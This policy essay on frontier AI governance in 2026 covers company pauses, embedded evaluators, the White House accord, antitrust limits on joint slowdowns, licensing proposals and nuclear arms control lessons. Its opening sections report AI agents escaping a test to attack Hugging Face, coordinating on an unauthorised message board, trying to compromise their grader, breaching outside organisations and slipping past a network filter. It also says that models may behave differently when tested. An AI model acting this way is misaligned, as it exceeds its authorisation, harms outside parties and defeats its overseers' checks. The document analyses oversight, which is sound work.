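In July 2026 AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, broke out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 1,200 agents took part in the test, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. Most ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. Hundreds joined the attack, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. They also tried to compromise the system grading them.

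The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026). OpenAI then let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate the incident. METR published its findings in late August.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. Meta has also reported a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed American government websites during the summer.

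Safety frameworks concentrate on what might happen once customers, criminals or other outsiders can use a model. In these cases the harm came from inside the companies, during tests meant to measure how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for a model that has reached the Critical level, and the company has to test a model to find out whether it has reached that level.

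The companies deserve some credit for reporting cases that might otherwise have stayed secret. But Anthropic's first disclosure came about three months after its earliest breach and two weeks after Hugging Face had made the problem public. The timing suggests that a developer's own monitoring can miss a serious failure for weeks or months, although it does not prove that publicity prompted the disclosure. If a failure never leaves the company's computers, no outside victim can report it.

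### Pauses, restrictions and a shelved model

In the two months after these disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic took several steps that slowed their work or reduced their sales, though no licensing law required them to.

| Step | What came before it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic stops outside cybersecurity tests and pauses riskier training for several weeks | Its own models' breaches |
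| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's cyber features | The Critical rating under its framework |
| OpenAI pauses other work in which its most capable models use tools | An agent's escape from network limits on 20 September, and the probing of government sites |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

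Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI's summer pause in training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. He also said that the industry might have to slow down so that society could prepare. Accounts differ on what caused the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to the agent that got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to the government websites. OpenAI said that it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

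The two Astra decisions are evidence that companies sometimes give up revenue for safety. Before customers had either model, OpenAI restricted one and, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters summarised, held back the other after its own tests. The training pauses are weaker evidence because they followed incidents that had already reached outside systems, and the company that paused also decided when it was safe to continue.

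The companies also faced other pressures. A model that gets into other people's computers without permission is hard to sell to a bank. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies, and the investigation had already been under way for weeks, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary hostile to the large developers. We can't separate the effect of the companies' promises from the effect of their fear of customers, courts and regulators.

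### Amodei's plan and the evaluators inside Anthropic

Support for a joint slowdown had been growing inside the companies. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, compared the rapid self-improvement he expected of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

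Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He gave two reasons for acting immediately. Developers were using AI to build better AI, which shortened the time between generations of models and left safety research behind. The Hugging Face attack had also shown that existing safeguards were inadequate. According to Holland & Knight's summary, he wanted developers to leave enough time to test and secure each model before releasing it or using it to train the next, though he did not ask for a halt.

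His plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards, for example that a model able to break into software on its own must pass certain safety tests before work on it continues. They might also limit training compute or the use of AI in AI research. Finally, non-democratic governments would join, with inspections to verify that everyone complied.

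Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the heads of the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Most endorsed only the general idea. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this.

Anthropic carried out its part on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the terms. Anthropic staff may tell the METR team whatever they would tell a colleague working on similar risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publish its assessments of risks and incidents, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined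 categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. A middle group of evaluators gets more information and can publish without permission.

These terms avoid two drawbacks that INPO's methods would have in AI: inspectors on loan from other firms, and secret reports. METR's staff do not work for a rival developer, but METR can work for several developers, so Anthropic withholds its architecture from them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR researchers on other projects cannot see the team's work.

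Amodei and Anthropic both compare the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says he thinks the comparison counts against them, because large banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure and six people can't audit a frontier developer. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

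The number of evaluators can grow, but a more basic difference is that a bank can't send its examiners away, because the law puts them there, while METR is inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. METR also can't order the company to stop a training run. It can publish its findings, which makes a hidden breach more likely to come out. A company that ended the arrangement after a critical report would also attract a good deal of attention.

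### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which joined the 2023 commitments, are not among the signatories. The text fills one page and describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. This includes risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the risk that a model breaks into other systems.
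- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and names no auditors. The signatories did not say what an auditor must test or what result would count as a failure.

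AI Central complains that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, and that the companies had publicly asked for stricter rules only weeks before. It also suspects a plan to shut out competitors. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the largest companies would have drafted rules they already meet, while smaller developers would have to set up the same measures from scratch.

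Both complaints have some merit, but they partly conflict. If the controls are as ordinary as AI Central claims, they should be fairly cheap to copy, at least for a developer rich enough to train a frontier model. The accord also adds an external check to controls that had mostly been left to each company. National Law Review considers it significant that the largest developers accepted a principle familiar from banking and accounting, that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls.

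The original text had no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met the companies on 3 December and set some. By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance with the accord. CNA mentions no penalty for missing a date and no rule on who may serve as an auditor.

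A federal task force, which Trump announced in October, is due to report at about the same time on the risks and opportunities of AI. It had 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord now has a timetable that outsiders can check, which the 2023 commitments lacked. But a company could meet every date while using a lenient auditor, or one who checks procedures rather than results, as happens in the chemical industry.

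### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Anthropic's conditional offer and Amodei's plan for common limits both depend on an agreement between competitors, which competition law may forbid. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without hearing a justification, and a joint pause looks much like one of these, an agreement between rivals simply to limit output.

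Felstead explains how the legal risk of a pausing scheme depends on its design. He starts from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, it runs little legal risk, but it can't count on the others to pause. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses, the companies have a better defence than under a single formal agreement, which carries the most risk.

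Commitments, notices, checks and penalties would make a pause hold, and a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed. A higher expected penalty makes cooperation more stable in the two-firm game, but the document that sets out the penalty could be the best evidence against both firms in court.

A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding led to poor work and endangered the public, and the Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient over AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

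The first case was filed on 18 September, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the former xAI. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly answered Amodei's essay, and that customers will get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The companies can reply that expressing sympathy for an idea in public is not a contract, and that each remains free to set its own pace. This defence is stronger the less the companies have coordinated.

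Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be deeply suspicious of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors.

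Distinguishing between sharing information and limiting development resolves much of this dispute. In 2014 the American competition authorities said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for sharing model flaws, incidents and defences, but a poor guide to agreements on release dates or the pace of research. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, likewise argues that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption. OpenAI's talks with its rivals may therefore be lawful even if Amodei's common limits on training would not be.

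Antitrust authorities could reduce the uncertainty without new legislation. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, though it says it drew them from across the political spectrum. In July 2026 the Justice Department again invited companies to ask in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 in response to such a request (Lent and Schwartz, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, 2026). Even if the department does not withdraw a letter, customers and state governments can still sue.

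Embedded evaluators avoid the antitrust problem because a company can invite them in without making an agreement with a competitor. That may be one reason this part of Amodei's plan went ahead first. For a joint pause, Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term. If the law required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, a court could hardly treat their stopping as a conspiracy.

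## Licensing: permission before building or release

Licensing requires a developer to wait for government approval before it trains or releases a model. A government can also regulate without licensing, by requiring a developer to disclose what it knows about a model's risks, to let outsiders audit its safety work, or to stop when an official or a court orders it to. A law that made developers stop at set thresholds, which Felstead considered the cleanest solution, would not have to involve licensing.

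A licence and a power to stop a model differ most when the evidence is unclear. The model stays off the market if the company must first show that it is safe, but goes on sale if the government must first show that it is dangerous. Nobody can yet show either for the most capable models, so the choice of rule could decide whether companies may sell them at all.

### What existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power over frontier models than any American state law does, but it doesn't require approval in advance. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations of training compute. It then has to assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the model and report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out how to do this, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. The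 Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American states ask for less. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the think tank CSIS, found that all nine share the same core: a safety framework, some publication of it, an assessment of each model's risks, and measures to reduce those risks. They differ on whether outsiders must check the work.

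| Law | Published safety framework | Outside audit or evaluation | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, possibly as a summary | Not mandatory under the Act; the code calls for it in many cases | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used one | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used one | No |
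| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Mandatory | No |

The 2025 versions of two other California bills deal with AI auditors. SB 813 would let the state recognise private bodies that certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain some protection in court if its model injured someone. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither version would require developers to get permission before building or releasing a model.

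The stricter American drafts mostly failed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to CSIS, legislators added mandatory outside audits to both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, then removed them. Illinois kept them in its own legislation. Since audit requirements have been this hard to pass, a licensing requirement will be harder.

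China has something close to a licence. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which in practice decides whether they may launch. Much of the review concerns political content, so it is poor evidence on whether officials can judge catastrophic risk, but it shows that a regulator can administer advance approval for a large number of models.

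At federal level, the United States relies on companies to submit models voluntarily. President Trump's executive order of 2 June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Export controls imposed ten days later barred non-citizens from two of Anthropic's models.

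### How a licence works

In the United States, the licence requirement applies to a physical object, the reactor, so a company knows long before it starts building that it must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It can apply for a construction permit first and an operating licence later, or for both together.

The NRC has to find reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the agency may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The NRC's 1986 policy statement set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of sudden death from accidents.

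As evidence, the applicant submits a safety analysis covering a list of possible accidents, such as the sudden break of a main cooling pipe. For that accident, the applicant must show by calculation that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), since hotter metal reacts quickly with steam and turns brittle. Engineers have checked such calculations against experiments, including tests in Idaho in which researchers cut off the coolant to a small reactor. NRC staff review the analysis, then a committee of independent experts does, and members of the public can demand a hearing.

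Once the plant runs, NRC inspectors work at the site every day. The owner may make small changes without approval but needs a licence amendment for any change that would raise the risk of an accident more than minimally. The NRC can change, suspend or revoke the licence, and in 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant to shut down.

Drug companies need permission at two points. Before a company tests a new drug on people, it must send laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. Before it sells the drug, it must present substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that the drug works, and the FDA weighs the benefits against the side effects. Once the drug is on sale, the company must report cases in which it harms patients. The health secretary can suspend an approval immediately if a drug poses an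 imminent hazard, as happened in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes medicine that could fatally acidify the blood.

AI licensing could follow the model used for nuclear reactors or the one used for medicines. A reactor-style licence would cap risk regardless of benefit, whereas a medicine-style licence would allow more risk from a more useful product. The medicine rules also cover products that are still experimental, which matters for AI because some of its worst damage has happened during testing.

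### Did reactor licensing buy safety?

American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the late 1970s, and then ordered none for about thirty years. Critics blame the NRC, which opened in 1975. They point out that no plant that began its application with the NRC produced power until 2023, when the first of two new reactors started at Vogtle in Georgia. Jack Devanney argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that the rule of keeping radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" has no stopping point, because whenever reactors become cheaper to build, the regulator can call a further precaution reasonable, and the saving disappears.

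Nuclear plants were also cancelled or ran over budget for reasons other than licensing. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates added to the cost of projects that took a decade to build. Utilities cancelled many coal plants too. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" items such as the supervision of labour, and found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. Some of the supervision may have been a response to regulation, which makes the two hard to separate. The new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, were licensed in 2012 and then ran about seven years late, at more than twice the expected cost, largely because of unfinished designs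 and contractors' failures.

The benefit is even harder to measure. Suppose licensing reduced the chance of a core meltdown to 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, the chance of 45 years without a meltdown would be about 64 per cent. If the true risk were three times higher, it would still be 26 per cent. The absence of a US meltdown since Three Mile Island is therefore compatible with very different levels of safety, and INPO may deserve part of the credit for it.

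The critics are probably right that a regulator blamed for accidents, but not for reactors that never get built, will ask for too much. But their evidence does not show that licensing alone stopped construction. France also licensed its reactors, and it built more than 50 in about two decades by repeating a few designs under a single state-owned utility. AI licensing would be more likely to resemble the American experience if every new model had to be reviewed from scratch.

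### Affirmative safety

The value of a licence depends on the evidence it requires. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should bear the burden of proof and present evidence, before they act, that the risk is below an acceptable level.

Reactor engineers make such a case by breaking an accident into steps. A plant might lose outside power about once in 33 years, a 0.03 chance in any year, and have two backup generators that each fail to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of losing all power is 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02, or about 1 in 83,000. If the second generator fails one time in ten when the first has failed, for example because both stand in the same basement, that chance is five times higher. At Fukushima in 2011, a single flood disabled nearly all the generators. The method can produce badly wrong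 estimates, but it gives a regulator specific numbers and assumptions to dispute.

Unlike a reactor, a language model has no pumps or generators with known failure rates. Researchers can't yet predict what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, so the developer mostly has to test the model as a whole. If *n* independent trials produce no dangerous result, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one answer in a million is dangerous therefore takes about three million trials without a dangerous answer. A developer can afford that many because it can run identical copies of the model cheaply, whereas nobody can test a thousand reactors to meltdown.

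However, the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Attackers search for requests that testers missed. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and customers connect models to tools and data that the developer never tried. Unlike a reactor, a model also has no fixed list of possible accidents to test for.

Proposals for federal oversight have already run into this difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the most important parts of one federal blueprint, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* similarly says that testers learn a lot by attacking a model but can't say when they have tested enough.

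Supporters of affirmative safety can reply that the government licensed reactors for years before anyone could calculate the risk in this way. The first full study of accident probabilities for American reactors appeared in 1975. Until then officials relied on containment buildings, distance from cities, and large margins for error. An AI regulator could similarly approve a model only for a few closely monitored customers, or forbid the release of its weights, until better evidence arrived. This is workable, but the regulator would then be approving a set of precautions, and could no longer claim that the developer had shown the risk to be below a set level.

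### Compute as a trigger

A licensing law also has to specify which models need a licence. Lawmakers would like to license the dangerous ones, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. A developer can, however, work out the training compute beforehand from the planned number of weights and tokens.

That is the main attraction of a compute threshold. More compute has also usually produced more capable models, and because compute is expensive, the threshold leaves out university laboratories and small firms. The hypothetical model described earlier, at 6 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall below both of the usual thresholds. If it had a trillion weights and were trained on 17 trillion tokens, it would just pass 10²⁶ operations.

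President Biden introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in an executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than that. No publicly known model had used that much, so the requirement applied only to future models. The EU chose a threshold of 10²⁵ a few weeks later. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the EU rule covered the leading model at the time. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws and federal bills have kept the 10²⁶ threshold, usually together with a minimum level of revenue or spending.

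The compute threshold is a crude measure of danger. A model trained mainly on biological data may need far less compute to be hazardous, and a fixed threshold misses more of the danger each year as developers get more performance from the same compute. The EU tries to address this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. Compute is therefore better for deciding which developers must submit evidence than for deciding which models are safe.

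### Federal proposals after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January, and any bills the old one has not passed by then lapse. If Trump vetoed an AI bill and every member voted on the override, it would take 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to succeed.

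The main proposals stood as follows at the start of December:

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | Power over a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for big spenders | Commerce Secretary | Temporary emergency orders | In House committee |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | The most advanced capabilities | Still under negotiation in September | Block release, with appeal to a court | No text published by mid-September |
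| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from developers with high AI revenue or research spending | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Court order against a near-term catastrophe | Private draft |
| American AI Security Act | Foundation models that Commerce would define | National Security Agency | Require changes before release | In House committees |
| National AI Charter Act | Being an AI company; releasing a high-risk system | Congress or a new authority | Refuse a charter or a release | Framework, not yet a bill |
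| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced models that meet technical criteria | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Refuse development or release | In committee |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed proposal, the *FRONTIER Act*, in the U.S. House in July 2026. Every developer above the compute threshold would have to publish a report on a new model no later than its release. A developer that also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. A developer with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" to assess its safety work continuously.

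Only these verifiers need a licence under the bill. A new Commerce Department official would grant the licences. The official would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the advice. A verifier therefore risks its business by being lenient. But the developer chooses and pays the verifier, and can look for a more lenient one.

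Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this test would allow a model worth $100 billion to society to carry a one-in-twenty chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is $50 billion. The test resembles the FDA's more than the NRC's, but an AI catastrophe could harm people who never used the model, whereas patients can refuse a medicine.

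If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, internal use or release for 45 days on preliminary findings, and for a renewable 90 days on full findings, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The government would have to justify the order, the company could challenge it in court, and violations would cost up to $10 million a day. The Act would bar federal officials from restricting a model on such grounds in any other way, which would limit improvised measures like the export controls of June.

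The bill would require the responsible official to set its compute threshold so that it covers the models that pose catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. But the official could only raise the threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it, as Altman told the Senate in 2023.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. But Lau and colleagues note that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. The July text would override state laws on the same subjects, while her new version would override only the weaker ones.

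Anthropic's draft gives the government less power. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The model would have to threaten, in the near term, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has done that much harm. The test is foreseeable risk, so the record of past damage isn't decisive, but a judge would probably give it weight.

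The Senate draft could go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophe and let the government block models it judges unsafe. This would amount to a licence if developers had to wait for the government's verdict, but the negotiators had not settled that point.

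The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would delay a model's release while the National Security Agency examined it for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The agency would have 30 days and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, MeriTalk reports.

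An older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would put the burden more firmly on developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would keep an advanced AI system off the market until the system met safety criteria in a Department of Energy programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its referral to committee that month. An earlier bill, in the 2023–24 U.S. Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and cloud computing, but it lapsed.

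Pramila Jayapal's plan would license the company as well as the model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes charters that expire after ten years. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. High-risk systems would also have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the idea because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators accept public terms before they do business. But specialist agencies license those industries, whereas a vote in Congress on each large AI company would invite lobbying over matters unrelated to safety. The framework also doesn't yet define an AI company.

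The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is the most restrictive. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause some advanced development, and then require authorisation both to develop and to release qualifying models. Some people who recklessly broke the law could face 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists among the bill's criteria for superintelligence the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. The scope of the ban depends on how the criteria combine. If either of these were enough alone, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July might already qualify.

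Others prefer to require disclosure and keep a power to halt AI work in reserve. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a SAFE AI Act that would require safety frameworks and incident reports, add what Jacobs called "targeted emergency authority", and let states go further. The full text is still to come, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

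### Objections to licensing

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the normal result, because a few companies care intensely about each rule while the public hardly notices. A licence is especially useful to incumbents, since it can keep competitors out altogether. Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio postpone a safety inspection, and in March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. The agency's inspector general concluded that officials had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

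High thresholds answer part of this objection. A start-up that has not spent $10 billion on AI wouldn't need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, whereas Jayapal's charters would burden even small companies. Thresholds don't prevent leniency, so the FRONTIER Act also relies on conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly congressional audit of the verifiers' independence, which would at least make capture easier to notice.

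Officials may also know too little to judge what they approve. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and the agency's staff did not fully understand a new flight-control system. That system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. AI regulators would have to hire experts whom developers pay far more than governments do, and the science they need is younger than aviation's. The US government has begun to build experience through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has agreements to test models from five leading developers before release, according to CSIS. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace officials because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. Using both officials and private testers seems more promising than relying on one group, provided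 that the agency can repeat the most important tests itself.

Delay does harm, for example by holding up medical research and repairs to security flaws. A deadline limits that harm, but if approval is automatic when it expires, the hardest cases are the most likely to get through unexamined because they take longest to examine. Giving the agency one extension and then requiring a reasoned decision would be safer. Exempting minor updates, as the NRC does for small changes to a plant, would let developers fix flaws without waiting for permission.

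A licence for release alone would not have helped prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a research model inside OpenAI. Regulators could adapt the NRC's two-step procedure and require one permit to begin a very large training run and another to release the resulting model. At the first step, officials could not know what the model would be able to do, so they could judge only the company's security, monitoring and plans for stopping. They could still require containment during tests, which is when the failures of 2026 occurred. The drawbacks are that government would supervise research, which the NRC does only by licensing research reactors, and that companies would have to reveal their plans much earlier.

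Finally, developers might move abroad. A law that applies to every model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained, removes much of the incentive, because a company could escape the law only by giving up its American customers. The EU already applies its AI Act to foreign developers in this way. Moving thousands of scarce chips and the people who use them is also expensive. The objection is stronger against a permit for training, since a company could train in a country that doesn't require one and apply only for permission to sell. It is strongest when a developer sells nothing in the United States and publishes its weights, because American regulators then have no licence to withdraw.

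## How nuclear weapons control works and where it has failed

Controlling a developer beyond the reach of a national licence would take an agreement between states. Governments have tried this most often with nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), they have made more than a dozen nuclear agreements that require verification, and international checks have been carried out for over 50 years. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although governments in the 1960s feared there would be many more. But inspectors have been unable to check Iran's stock of enriched uranium since June 2025, and no treaty has limited the American and Russian arsenals since February 2026.

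### Why the material matters more than the design

Natural uranium won't explode because only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the form that can sustain the very fast chain reaction a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical and only about 1 per cent heavier. Enrichment plants separate the two by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which drives the heavier molecules outwards. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only very slightly, so a plant needs thousands.

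Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, the usual grade for weapons, takes about 193 units if the plant's waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. A bomb programme that wanted 25 kg of uranium-235 would need about 28 kg of this material, which takes some 5,400 units to make. That is a year's work for roughly 6,000 centrifuges of the type Iran first installed.

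A country with a large stock of reactor fuel has done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and a country with uranium enriched to 60 per cent has done almost all of it. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the others leaves uranium enriched to 5 per cent, about the level in power-station fuel. Removing another 128 brings it to about 60 per cent, and removing only 4 more brings it to nearly 90 per cent.

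The other route is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, and a country then has to extract it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. The fuel is so radioactive that workers have to dissolve and separate it by remote control, behind thick concrete. The reactor gives off heat that satellites can detect, and reprocessing releases krypton gas that detectors can pick up from far away.

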